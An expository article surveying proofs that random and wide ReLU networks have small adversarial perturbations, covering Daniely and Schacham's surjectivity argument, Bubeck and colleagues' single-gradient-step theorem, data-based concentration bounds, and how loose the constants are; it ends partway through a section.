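# Proofs that random and wide neural networks have adversarial examples

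## Adversarial perturbations and the example of a random linear classifier

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that differs very little from an ordinary input but gets a different answer. In the usual illustration, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then gives it another label after someone adds a pattern to the pixels that is too faint for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Biggio and colleagues, demonstrated the effect in 2013. Researchers proposed defences, but attackers quickly broke most of them. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists seven defences from a single 2018 conference that later attacks defeated.

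Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested early on that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. Since 2020, a series of theorems has developed a version of this idea for random networks, whose weights are chosen at random, as they are before training. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first of these theorems for Euclidean distance, assuming that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Later papers removed most of the restrictions on width. A random network has not been trained, so neither the training data nor the training procedure can explain its adversarial examples. Even a linear function with random coefficients has them, and several of the proofs work by showing that a random network resembles such a function near a given input.

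### Classifiers, networks and the size of a change

The theorems concern classifiers with two possible answers. Such a classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes a real number f(x). It outputs "yes" if f(x) is positive and "no" if it is negative. The input dimension d is 784 for a 28 by 28 grey image and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image with three numbers per pixel. The points where f equals zero form the boundary between the two answers. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ, much shorter than x, for which f(x + δ) and f(x) have opposite signs.

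"Shorter" depends on how length is measured. The ℓ2 length, written ‖δ‖, is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any single coordinate. A change of ℓ2 length 1 spread evenly across all d coordinates has ℓ∞ length 1/√d, so in high dimension a change of fixed ℓ2 length can be too small to see in any pixel. Some attacks instead limit how many coordinates may change, but not by how much. Shamir and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks (defined below) are vulnerable to such attacks under mild conditions. Daniely and Schacham objected with a small example, in which a linear classifier has coefficients of size at most 1/√d, and an input has coordinates between −1 and 1 and output at least 1. Flipping the answer by changing one coordinate requires changing it by at least √d. At d = 784 that is 28, which a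 simple range check would catch because the coordinate should stay between −1 and 1.

Inputs have length √d, so their coordinates are about 1 in size. A perturbation of length 1 is then 1/√d times as long as the input.

In a fully connected ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, and the ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The last layer is a single weighted sum without a ReLU. With two hidden layers, f(x) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x)), where σ is the ReLU and the W's are matrices of weights. In a random network, each weight is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance equal to one divided by the width of the previous layer, or by the input dimension d for the first layer. This variance keeps the signals at roughly the same size from layer to layer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) point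 out in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that this choice is only a convenience for ReLU networks, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies f by the same constant and does not move the decision boundary.

The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f with respect to the input coordinates, and it points in the direction in which f increases fastest. A gradient step moves the input from x to x + η∇f(x), where η has the opposite sign to f(x). Gradient flow moves the input continuously, recomputing the gradient at every moment, and is the limit of many gradient steps as their size shrinks to zero. A theorem about a single step concerns one of the attacks that need the least computation, since the attacker computes only one gradient.

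### The linear classifier in numbers

Let f(x) = w·x, where w has d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d. For an input of length √d the output is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. The input gradient is w itself, at every point, and its length is very close to 1: at d = 784 it lies within about 5% of 1 in nineteen draws out of twenty. The boundary is a flat hyperplane at right angles to w, and the distance from x to it is

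|w·x| / ‖w‖.

The numerator is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable and the denominator is nearly 1, so the median distance is about 0.67 regardless of dimension. But the input's length grows like √d.

| Input dimension d | Length of the input | Median ℓ2 distance to the boundary | As a share of the input's length | Share that suffices in 95% of draws | Median ℓ∞ change that flips the sign |
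|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 | 0.67 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 0.030 |
| 150,528 | 388 | 0.67 | 0.17% | 0.51% | 0.0022 |

The last column assumes an attacker who moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its coefficient. Coordinates are about 1 in size, so for the colour image, changing each one by about 0.2% is enough.

The output is a sum of d products, each about 1/√d in size, with signs that are as good as random. The products mostly cancel, so the sum is about 1, whereas it would be about √d if their signs agreed. An attacker can use the signs of w to give every product in w·δ the sign opposite to the output's, so changing each coordinate by about 1/√d is enough to bring the output to zero. A perturbation of length 1 in a random direction typically moves the output by only about 1/√d, or 0.036 at d = 784, and random noise has to be about as long as the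 input before it flips a typical answer.

Perturbations much shorter than ‖x‖/√d rarely change the output sign of a random linear classifier. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation δ moves the output by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so it needs length at least |w·x|/‖w‖ to reach the boundary. That distance is small only when the random output happens to fall near zero. A perturbation of length 0.1 suffices in about 8% of draws of w, and one of length 0.01 in about 0.8%. For this reason, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) calls ‖x‖/√d essentially the smallest possible order of perturbation. The paper says this lower bound holds with high probability, meaning a probability that tends to 1 as the dimension grows. Strictly, that is true for perturbations that shrink faster than ‖x‖/√d, but a fixed small multiple of ‖x‖/√d keeps a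 small chance of success in any dimension. The argument covers only linear classifiers. A particular network could be more fragile, but no theorem general enough to include linear classifiers can guarantee shorter perturbations.

### Why nearly linear is enough

A network is not linear, but the calculation survives if it is close to linear in a small region around x. Daniely and Mehalel set the argument out in its barest form, with two constants a and C that do not depend on the dimension. With high probability over the weights:

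1. the output is of order 1, |f(x)| ≤ a;
2. the input gradient is not small, ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C;
3. the input gradient barely changes nearby: at every point within distance 2a/C of x, it differs from ∇f(x) by a vector of length at most C/3.

The gradient then has length at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout that ball. A gradient flow path of length 2a/C starting at x stays in the ball and changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This exceeds a, so the sign flips. The path has constant length, while the input has length √d.

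For a single gradient step the tool is a short inequality from Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Take a step u = η∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². If f were exactly linear, this step would change the output by exactly η. Their Lemma 1 bounds the error:

|f(x + u) − (f(x) + η)| ≤ |η| · ρ,

where ρ is the largest value of ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ over all δ no longer than the step. To prove it, follow the output along the straight segment from x to x + u. Its rate of change at each point is the product of u with the gradient at that point. With the gradient at x in its place the rate would be η, and the difference between the two gradients contributes at most ‖u‖ times the length of that difference, which is at most |η|ρ. Adding up along the segment gives the bound.

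With η = −2f(x), the linear prediction for the new output is −f(x) and the error is at most 2ρ|f(x)|, so the sign flips whenever ρ is below one half. The step has length 2|f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, twice the distance to the boundary of the corresponding linear function. Daniely and Mehalel's three bounds guarantee the flip because they keep ρ at or below one third and the step inside the ball.

The argument depends on local linearity, the condition that the gradient barely changes. Suppose f(x) = 1 and the gradient at x has length 1, but the output falls off as e^(−t) at distance t along the downhill direction. A linear prediction puts the boundary at distance 1, but the output never reaches zero along that line because the slope shrinks as fast as the output does. Most of the effort in the papers on random networks goes into ruling out this behaviour. This takes extra care for ReLU networks, whose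 gradient jumps each time a neuron switches on or off. Bartlett and colleagues observe that these jumps don't matter as long as the total change in the gradient is small compared with its length.

Trained networks do not always meet the condition. As Bubeck and colleagues recall, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) to build networks that somewhat resist single-step attacks. Madry and colleagues then showed that multi-step attacks still fooled those networks. A single gradient step that fails to fool a network is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial perturbation exists.

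### Fixed input, random weights

Daniely and Schacham, Bartlett and colleagues, and Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, all fix a non-zero input before drawing the weights. The probability is therefore over the random weights, and the input can be anything non-zero, natural or artificial, as long as it was chosen without looking at the weights.

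A guarantee for each fixed input implies one for most inputs of a single random network. Suppose that for each fixed input, the attack fails with probability at most ε over the random weights. Take any distribution of inputs, and let q be the share of them on which the attack fails for a given network. The average of q over networks is the probability of failure when both the input and the network are random, so it is also at most ε. By Markov's inequality, q is at least √ε with probability at most √ε. If ε is one in ten thousand, then for at least 99% of random networks the attack succeeds on more than 99% of the inputs. Daniely and Schacham derive their Corollary 3.1 this way, for an arbitrary input distribution.

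Most inputs to a random linear classifier have a short adversarial perturbation, but not all do. Someone who knows the weight vector w can choose an input of length √d that points along it. This input is at distance √d from the boundary, so no short perturbation flips its classification. Such inputs are unusual, but they illustrate a difficulty with trained networks. Training adjusts the weights to the data, so the weights are no longer independent of the training images, and the theorems do not directly apply to those images.

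On a task with two equally common classes, a random classifier is right about half the time, so flipping its answer is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. Bubeck and colleagues therefore count a perturbation as adversarial if it is much shorter than the input and changes the sign of the output, regardless of the true label. Other definitions use the true label. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), for example, measures the probability that some point near the input gets a label other than the input's true one. By that measure, a random classifier would fail on about half of all inputs even without a perturbation. The sign-flip definition instead measures the stability of the output, which is meaningful even for a random network.

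### Fragility from the data and fragility from the network

An older group of theorems reaches a similar-looking conclusion, but allows any classifier and instead makes assumptions about the data. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) collects a number of them. They all rely on concentration of measure, which means that in high dimension, if a set contains half of a widely spread distribution, nearly all the rest lies a short distance from the set.

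Shafahi and colleagues prove a version for data on a sphere of radius √d. If the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to a class, then a random point of that class is either misclassified or within distance r of a point with another label, with probability at least about 1 − 0.63·V·exp(−r²/2). Here V is the highest density of the class relative to the uniform density on the sphere. For a class spread evenly over half the sphere, V is 2, and at r = 3 the probability is at least about 98.6%. This distance does not grow with d, so relative to the input's norm it shrinks like 1/√d, as for random networks.

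*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function turns random Gaussian vectors into images. If that function stretches distances by at most a factor of L, and no class takes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier, more than 80% of images are within distance 2L of an image that gets a different answer. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains in terms of half-spaces. Among sets of equal probability, half-spaces grow least when one adds every point within a given distance. For Gaussian inputs and two equally likely answers, the median distance to a flat boundary is 0.67, and the inequality implies that no other classifier has a larger median distance. The random linear classifier is therefore as robust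 as a classifier can be on such data.

The two kinds of theorem no longer lead to the same conclusion when the data are less spread out. Suppose every input of one class lies near a point p of length √d, and every input of the other near −p. The classifier that checks the sign of p·x keeps its output under any change much shorter than the input. A random linear classifier still changes its output at a median distance of 0.67 on the same inputs. Daniely and Schacham consider such cases the interesting ones, because people solve the tasks in question without being fooled by adversarial examples, so some robust classifier must exist. Fawzi and colleagues use the same premise to draw a conclusion about the data. If human vision is robust, they argue, then no smooth function of many Gaussian numbers can describe natural images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* adds the converse result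 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, with much of its probability in a small part of the space.

In a thought experiment, Shafahi and colleagues replace each pixel of a 28 by 28 handwritten digit from the MNIST collection with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels. This adds no information, but it quadruples the dimension and doubles the image's length as a vector. They prove that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier also doubles, so it stays the same as a share of the image's length. For a random linear classifier, the median perturbation needed falls from 2.4% of the image's length to 1.2%. The extra pixels therefore make a random linear classifier more fragile, although they do not make the task harder to solve robustly.

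Fawzi and colleagues give one empirical estimate of how much of the fragility of real classifiers comes from the data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their bound implies that perturbations at most 10% as long as the image vector fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. The measured size was about 0.02% for two ordinary trained networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the bound is 50 to 500 times larger than what attackers needed. Part of that gap may exist because the bound is loose, as Fawzi and colleagues suspect, and the rest must come from the networks.

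## Random ReLU networks whose layers shrink

Daniely and Schacham started from an earlier result that also makes no assumption about the data. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued that an attacker can move almost any input of a ReLU network with m classes into any chosen class by changing only about m of its coordinates. The argument covers trained networks of any depth and width, including convolutional ones.

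### Changing a few coordinates by any amount

Shamir and colleagues present their argument as an algorithm. A network with m classes computes m scores. Its ReLUs divide the input space into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. The attacker takes the input x, picks any input y that the network assigns to the target class, and draws a straight line between them. As a point moves along this line, its scores trace a path from the scores of x to the scores of y. The attacker then returns to x and holds all but m of its coordinates fixed. Within a region, an m by m matrix maps changes in the free coordinates to changes in the scores, and the attacker inverts it to find how to change the coordinates so that the scores follow the path. The attacker computes a new matrix at the border of each new region and continues. If the procedure reaches the end of the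 path, the altered x has the same scores as y but differs from the original x in only m coordinates.

Sometimes the procedure gets stuck at a border because the linear map on the far side sends it straight back. In experiments by Shamir and colleagues, freeing one more coordinate was enough to solve this. For a trained ten-class MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, they found 11 of the 784 pixels that could be changed to give a handwritten 7 the scores of any other digit. Many runs failed to converge, and with 10 pixels the algorithm found no solution. Shamir and colleagues did not prove that the procedure always reaches its target.

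The number of changed coordinates stays small because the algorithm keeps returning to the same ones. Their values can change by a large amount, and the analysis allows every input to be any real number. Many tiny moves can also add up to a large Euclidean distance, so the argument does not cover ℓ2 perturbations. Shamir and colleagues listed that case as an open question.

The linear classifier in Daniely and Schacham's objection to this result shows how large the drift can be. An attacker who changes k coordinates instead of one still has to move one of them by at least √d/k, which is more than 9 when k = 3 and d = 784. If the coordinates have to stay between −1 and 1, none of them can change by more than 2, so the attacker has to change at least √d/2 of them. That is 14 coordinates for the handwritten digit and 194 for the colour image.

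Random networks show similar growth when the changes to the input are bounded. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied wide random ReLU networks whose inputs are strings of n bits. They proved that the nearest string that the network classifies differently is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away from a given input. This bound is about 4 flips for 784 bits and about 45 for 150,528.

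### The theorem for Euclidean distance

Daniely and Schacham bound the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but they must assume that the weights are random. Their network is fully connected, with a fixed number t of weight matrices and a single output. Its widths are d₁, …, d_t, where d₁ = d is the input dimension and the rest are the widths of the hidden layers. Theorem 3.1 assumes that d_{j+1} = o(d_j), meaning that the ratio of each width to the one before tends to zero as d grows, and that the width of the last hidden layer still grows with d. Hidden layers of width d^0.8 and d^0.6 meet both conditions, and for the colour image they would have about 13,900 and 1,280 neurons.

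Under these conditions, for any non-zero input x₀ fixed before the weights are drawn, gradient flow of length Õ(‖x₀‖/√d) starting at x₀ flips the sign of the output with high probability. The tilde hides a logarithmic factor. For an input of norm √d, the flow has length at most C√(ln d), where C depends on the number of layers but not on d. √(ln d) grows only from 2.6 at d = 784 to 3.5 at d = 150,528.

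The logarithm appears because the output is roughly Gaussian, so its size has no fixed upper limit. The probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds √(ln d) in absolute value is about 1% at d = 784 and tends to zero as d grows. If an attack only had to work in 95% of draws, a constant could replace the logarithm.

One condition in Theorem 3.1 looks too weak. The theorem lets the last hidden layer grow arbitrarily slowly, but its proof relies on Theorem 3.3, which requires that layer to grow faster than ln d. Corollary 3.1, the version for most inputs of a single network, includes the stronger condition, which is safer to assume throughout.

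### Matrices that reach every direction

The proof depends on a property called surjectivity. A matrix W with k rows and d columns is c-surjective if, for every target vector of length at most c, some input vector of length at most 1 lands exactly on it. Geometrically, W turns the unit ball into an ellipsoid, and c can be as large as the ellipsoid's shortest radius, which is the smallest singular value of W. Three facts matter for the proof:

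- A matrix with more rows than columns is never surjective, because its outputs fill only part of the target space.
- A matrix with a single row is c-surjective exactly when that row has length at least c.
- The product of two c-surjective matrices is c²-surjective. The outer matrix reaches any target of length c² from some vector of length at most c, and the inner matrix reaches that vector from an input of length at most 1.

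These facts apply to the input gradient because, at a given point x, the network computes a product of matrices,

f(x) = W_t^x ⋯ W_2^x W_1^x x,

where W_i^x is the i-th weight matrix with zeros in the columns that belong to switched-off neurons. The gradient at x is the product W_t^x ⋯ W_1^x, which is a single row. If every one of these masked matrices is c-surjective, the gradient has length at least c^t.

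A random matrix with many more columns than rows is surjective with high probability. Its smallest singular value is about 1 − √(k/d), or 0.9 when it has a hundred times as many columns as rows. Deleting half of the columns, chosen without looking at the matrix, would leave about 0.6. But the path of the gradient flow, and therefore the set of neurons that are off along it, depends on all the weights. Daniely and Schacham therefore use a stronger property that covers even the worst choice of deleted columns. W is (c₁, c₂)-surjective if every selection of at least a fraction c₁ of its columns forms a c₂-surjective matrix.

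Their Theorem 3.2 shows that random matrices have this property, except with probability exponentially small in d, if k is at most a small fraction c₃ of d. The proof fixes an output direction, a unit vector y with k coordinates. The row yᵀW then consists of d independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/d, and deleting columns of W deletes entries of this row. The worst deletion removes the entries that are largest in absolute value, so for this y, checking that one case covers all of the exponentially many subsets of columns. If only the smallest fifth of the entries remain, the row still has length about 0.065 when d is large.

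The proof covers all output directions with a finite grid, fine enough that every direction lies close to a grid point. The number of grid points is exponential in k, while the chance of failure at each one is exponentially small in d. The total chance of failure is therefore small as long as k is a small enough fraction of d. A geometric argument then extends the result from the grid to every direction, but halves the constant.

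The proof needs the layers to shrink at this step, but by less than Theorem 3.1 assumes. Because the proof uses c₁ = 1/5, each layer's width only has to be at most a fixed fraction c₃ of the previous layer's, and the ratio does not have to tend to zero. Daniely and Schacham give no value for c₃, but it cannot exceed 1/5, since d/5 columns cannot span a space of more than d/5 dimensions.

### From surjectivity to a sign flip

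Let x₀ have length √d. With high probability, the output at x₀ is at most √(ln d) in absolute value, and in every layer at least two fifths of the neurons receive an input of at least c₂. Roughly half of the neurons receive a positive input, so the threshold c₂ excludes only those whose input is very close to zero.

Let x be any point within distance R = c₂^(−t) √(ln d) of x₀. Each weight matrix stretches vectors by at most a constant factor, and a ReLU never increases distances, so the vector of inputs to the neurons in each layer moves by at most a constant times √(ln d). A neuron whose input was at least c₂ at x₀ switches off only if its input falls by at least c₂, which adds at least c₂² to the squared length of the movement. That squared length is at most a constant times ln d, so at most a constant times ln d of these neurons can switch off. Other neurons may switch on, but that only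 adds columns, which is harmless.

Every layer is much wider than ln d, so more than one fifth of its neurons are still active at x. All the masked matrices at x are therefore c₂-surjective, and the gradient has length at least c₂^t. This holds simultaneously at every point of the ball.

The last step is the same as for nearly linear functions. A gradient flow of length R moves the output towards zero by at least c₂^t × R = √(ln d), which is enough to flip its sign.

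Within the ball, the gradient may change direction, and its length may vary anywhere between c₂^t and c₂^(−t). The proof only rules out a gradient that vanishes as the output approaches zero. This requirement is weaker than local linearity, so the guarantee about the attack is weaker too. Gradient flow follows the gradient as it turns, but a single step along the starting gradient may end at a point where the gradient has a different direction and the output has hardly changed. Daniely and Schacham's guarantee therefore covers gradient flow and gradient descent with sufficiently small steps.

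Gradient flow is still much closer to what attackers do than the algorithm of Shamir and colleagues, who describe their method as slower and more complicated than existing gradient attacks. Daniely and Schacham consider this closeness an advantage, because a theorem about gradient methods helps explain why attackers find adversarial examples so easily.

The proof uses randomness only to show that the weights and the input have the required properties. Theorem 3.3 applies to any network, trained or not, if its weights and the input have these properties. Daniely and Schacham did not check whether trained weight matrices have them, and a direct check would involve a huge number of column subsets.

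### How large the constants are

A NeurIPS reviewer of Daniely and Schacham's paper pointed out that its constant is exponential in the depth, and the meta-reviewer warned that the big-O notation could hide large constants. A rough calculation supports the warning. With c₁ = 1/5, a row length of 0.065 and the loss of a factor of two, c₂ is at most about 0.03. For a network with one hidden layer (t = 2) and d = 784, the theorem then bounds the flow length by about 2,400. The input has length 28, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size. The bound drops below the input's length only when d exceeds roughly 15 million, and each further layer multiplies the bound by about 30.

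The bound is this loose because it allows for the worst possible set of switched-off neurons. In a random network, about half of the neurons in each layer are off at a given input, and which ones are off is close to random. The mean squared length of the gradient is then 2^(−(t−1)), so with one hidden layer the gradient typically has length about 0.7, while the proof guarantees a length of only 0.001. The theorem correctly describes how the perturbation scales with the dimension, but its constants don't indicate how far an attacker has to move in a network of ordinary size.

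### The experiment on handwritten digits

Several reviewers also asked for experiments, and the published paper includes a small one on MNIST. Daniely and Schacham rescaled the images to length 28, the square root of the number of pixels, and trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones. For each of 1,000 sampled images, they used gradient descent on the input to look for a point where the network's answer flips. For most images they found one within a few units, where one unit is 3.6% of the image's length. This is far less than the distance the proof guarantees, but several times the median distance of 0.67 for a random linear classifier.

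Theorem 3.1 does not cover these networks, because they were no longer random after training and all but the shallowest have consecutive hidden layers of equal width. A 100 by 100 matrix stops being surjective as soon as a single neuron switches off, so Theorem 3.3 does not apply to them either. The experiment also uses only one input dimension, so it does not test whether the distance stays the same as d grows, which is the theorem's main claim.

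Daniely and Schacham did not report distances for untrained networks of the same shape, but De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) compared random and trained networks in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*. The distances were very close on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 training shortened them by a factor of about three. Training therefore did not remove the short perturbations that random networks have on either data set.

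Daniely and Schacham conjectured that Theorem 3.1 holds without the shrinking condition and that a similar theorem holds for convolutional networks. Bubeck et al. and Bartlett et al. later proved the first conjecture for a wide range of widths.

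## Random two-layer networks with many neurons

Daniely and Schacham's proof fails once the hidden layer is wider than the input, because a weight matrix with more rows than columns cannot be surjective. Bubeck and colleagues proved Daniely and Schacham's conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, up to widths far beyond the input dimension. They also showed that one gradient step is enough, whereas the earlier proof needed gradient flow. Their proof replaces the surjectivity argument by showing that the network is nearly linear around the input and then applying the single-step inequality above.

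The network computes

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)],

where k is the number of hidden neurons and ψ is the activation function, either the ReLU or a smooth curve such as tanh. Each w_ℓ is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, and each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The factor 1/√k gives the output weights variance 1/k, as in the rest of this subject. Random signs in place of Gaussian output weights only simplify the proof, and Bubeck and colleagues expect it to carry over to Gaussian ones with minor changes.

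### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers smooth activations. The function ψ must not be constant, and both ψ and its derivative must have a bounded rate of change. Tanh qualifies, but the ReLU does not, because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1. For a chosen failure probability γ, the theorem requires

k ≥ C₁ ln³(1/γ) and d ≥ C₂ ln(k/γ) ln(1/γ),

with constants that depend only on ψ. Take any input of length √d, fixed before the draw of the weights, and move it to x + η∇f(x), where η has the opposite sign to f(x) and |η| = C₃√ln(1/γ) / ‖∇f(x)‖². With probability at least 1 − γ, the output changes sign. The step has length at most C₄√ln(1/γ).

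The theorem's minimum width does not depend on d, and its maximum width is subexponential in d because ln k must stay well below d. For a fixed γ, the step length is constant. If γ shrinks like 1/d, the step length grows like √(ln d), the same rate as in Daniely and Schacham's theorem.

Theorem 2 reaches the same conclusion for the ReLU, but over a narrower range of widths. In their April 2021 preprint, Bubeck and colleagues required

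k ≥ C₁ d ln²d and d/ln d ≥ C₂ ln⁴k · ln(1/γ).

With C₁ = 1, the lower limit is about 35,000 neurons at d = 784. The upper limit is about exp(d^0.24), and Bubeck and colleagues say that a modified proof would allow any exponent below one half. The version they published at NeurIPS later that year requires only about ln⁶d neurons, so for large d it also covers widths near d. They left open the case of widths exponential in d, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) later removed the upper limit.

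For the ReLU, the input can have any non-zero length, because rescaling the input only rescales the output. A smooth activation behaves differently on large and small numbers, so Theorem 1 requires inputs whose length is of order √d. Both theorems also hold for networks with a bias, a constant added to each neuron's sum. Bubeck and colleagues treat the bias as an extra input coordinate and leave it unperturbed.

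### The size of the output, the gradient and the curvature

Since x has length √d, each w_ℓ·x is a standard Gaussian. The output is a sum of k independent terms with random signs, divided by √k. Cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent, so the mean square of f(x) equals the mean of ψ(X)² for a standard Gaussian X. For the ReLU this is 1/2, so the output is typically about 0.71 in size at any width and dimension.

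The gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + a_kψ′(w_k·x)w_k].

Each w_ℓ has length about 1, so the mean squared length of the gradient is the mean of ψ′(X)², again 1/2 for the ReLU. The proof also requires the squared length to be close to this mean in almost every draw. Bubeck and colleagues show this by removing from each w_ℓ its component along x. The remainder is independent of w_ℓ·x, and therefore of the factor ψ′(w_ℓ·x). Given these factors, the part of the gradient orthogonal to x is a Gaussian vector with d − 1 coordinates of equal variance, whose length hardly varies when d is large.

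For a wide ReLU network, the output and the gradient are both 0.71 times as large as for the random linear classifier. Their ratio is therefore the same, and the linear approximation gives the same predicted median distance to the boundary, 0.67.

The second derivative measures how fast the gradient turns. Along a fixed unit direction u it is

(1/√k) · [a₁(w₁·u)²ψ″(w₁·x) + … + a_k(w_k·u)²ψ″(w_k·x)].

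Each w_ℓ·u is about 1/√d in size, so its square is about 1/d. The random signs and the factor 1/√k keep the whole sum, which is the curvature along u, at about 1/d. But an attacker may choose the direction with the largest curvature. Covering the unit sphere takes a number of directions exponential in d, and the largest of that many Gaussian numbers is about √d times their typical size. The largest curvature in any direction is therefore about √d × 1/d = 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

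Moving the input a distance R then changes the gradient by at most about R/√d. The gradient has length of order 1, so the network is close to linear as long as R is much smaller than √d, the length of the input. Flipping the sign of the output takes a distance of only order 1, which is well within this range when d is large.

### A grid of directions and points

The curvature estimate is a heuristic. The proof bounds the change in the gradient directly, for every perturbation δ of length at most R at once. The length of a vector equals its largest inner product with a unit vector v, so Bubeck and colleagues study

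Φ(v, δ) = v · (∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ))

over all pairs of a unit direction v and a perturbation δ.

For a single pair chosen in advance, Φ is small. It is again a sum of k independent terms with random signs, divided by √k. In each term, w_ℓ·v is about 1/√d, and ψ′ changes by at most L|w_ℓ·δ|, which is about LR/√d, where L is the largest rate of change of ψ′. Their product is therefore at most about LR/d. By Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its mean, the probability that Φ exceeds t·LR/d falls roughly like exp(−t²), up to constants in the exponent.

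A gradient step depends on the weights, so Φ has to be small for all pairs at once. Like Daniely and Schacham, Bubeck and colleagues use a grid, with spacing 1/k over the pairs, and add up the chances of failure at its points (the union bound). A pair has 2d coordinates, so the grid has at most (10kR)^(2d) points, a limit of 10^7840 for d = 784, k = 1,000 and R = 10. The probability of failure at each point falls like exp(−t²), so a t of about √(d ln(Rk)) is enough to keep the sum small. The bound on Φ rises from LR/d to about LR√(ln(Rk)/d), which is still small.

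Points between the grid points need one more estimate. Bubeck and colleagues show that Φ changes by at most about LR√k per unit of distance. With a spacing of 1/k, moving from any pair to the nearest grid point costs at most about LR/√k. Apart from constants and the dependence on γ, the gradient therefore changes within distance R by at most

LR · (√(ln(Rk)/d) + 1/√k).

The limit on the width in Theorem 1 comes from this step. A wider network needs a finer grid, which has more points, and ln k enters the bound. Bubeck and colleagues describe their estimate of how fast Φ changes as naive, and they suspect that a better one could remove the limit for smooth activations.

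### Counting the ReLU neurons that switch

A ReLU network has no useful second derivative, because its gradient changes only in jumps. Bubeck and colleagues use one argument for changes to the input of ordinary size and another for very small changes.

Few neurons switch under a perturbation chosen in advance. A neuron can switch between x and x + δ only if |w_ℓ·δ| is at least |w_ℓ·x|. This is rare because |w_ℓ·δ| is about R/√d, while w_ℓ·x is a standard Gaussian. Bubeck and colleagues bound the probability by R√(2 ln d/d) + 1/d. The exact probability is the angle between x and x + δ divided by 180°. If a share p of the neurons switches, the change in the gradient has length about √p. This gives the following figures for a wide network and a perturbation at right angles to the input.

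| Input dimension d | Length of the perturbation | Neurons that switch | Change in the gradient, as a share of its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 784 | 10 | 11% | 47% |
| 150,528 | 1 | 0.08% | 4% |
| 150,528 | 10 | 0.8% | 13% |

A ReLU network is thus less linear than a smooth one. As the dimension d grows, the typical change in its gradient shrinks like d^(−1/4), while the largest change for a network with a smooth activation shrinks like d^(−1/2).

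The same grid works for such moves, but the argument no longer extends from a grid point to the points near it. With a smooth activation, a short enough move changes Φ by an arbitrarily small amount. With a ReLU, a neuron's input may be exactly at its threshold, where an arbitrarily small move can switch the neuron and make Φ jump, however fine the grid is. In d dimensions, the switching surfaces of d different neurons can all meet at one point, and an arbitrarily small move from there can switch any of them.

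Bubeck and colleagues count the neurons that can switch within a distance ε of a grid point. Each neuron can do so with a probability of about 2ε, because w_ℓ·(x + δ) has to lie within about ε of zero. They set ε = R^(−4/3)k^(−4), which is small enough that no neuron can switch near a typical grid point, but the grid is so large that some of its points are exceptions. The probability that s neurons can switch near a given point is at most about (2kε)^s, and the grid has at most (10R/ε)^(2d) points. With s = 4d, the product of these two bounds is tiny, so with high probability at most 4d neurons can switch near any grid point.

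A group of 4d neurons cannot do much in a network with far more neurons than that. Any such group contributes a vector of length at most about √(d/k), times a logarithmic factor, to the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues prove this with another union bound, over all the possible groups. The contribution is small only if k is much larger than d, and this is why the preprint needs at least d ln²d neurons. Altogether, the gradient changes within distance R by at most

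20 · (R ln²(Rk) √(ln d/d))^(1/4) + 40 √(d/k) ln(Rk).

As in Daniely and Schacham's theorem, the constants are much larger than necessary for real networks. For the linear activation ψ(t) = t, the proof of Theorem 1 allows a step of length up to 64√ln(1/γ), or 111 at γ = 5%, although a length of 1.96 suffices in 95% of draws. An input is longer than 111 only if d exceeds about 12,000. For the ReLU, the first term of the bound above falls below half of the gradient's typical length only when d is around 10²³, even for R = 1, in large part because the power 1/4 makes the term shrink only like d^(−1/8). Evidence for networks of ordinary size therefore has to come from simulations.

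### One direction that works for every input

Bubeck and colleagues remark that for the ReLU they could replace the gradient with the signed sum of the weight vectors,

u = (1/√k) · (a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k).

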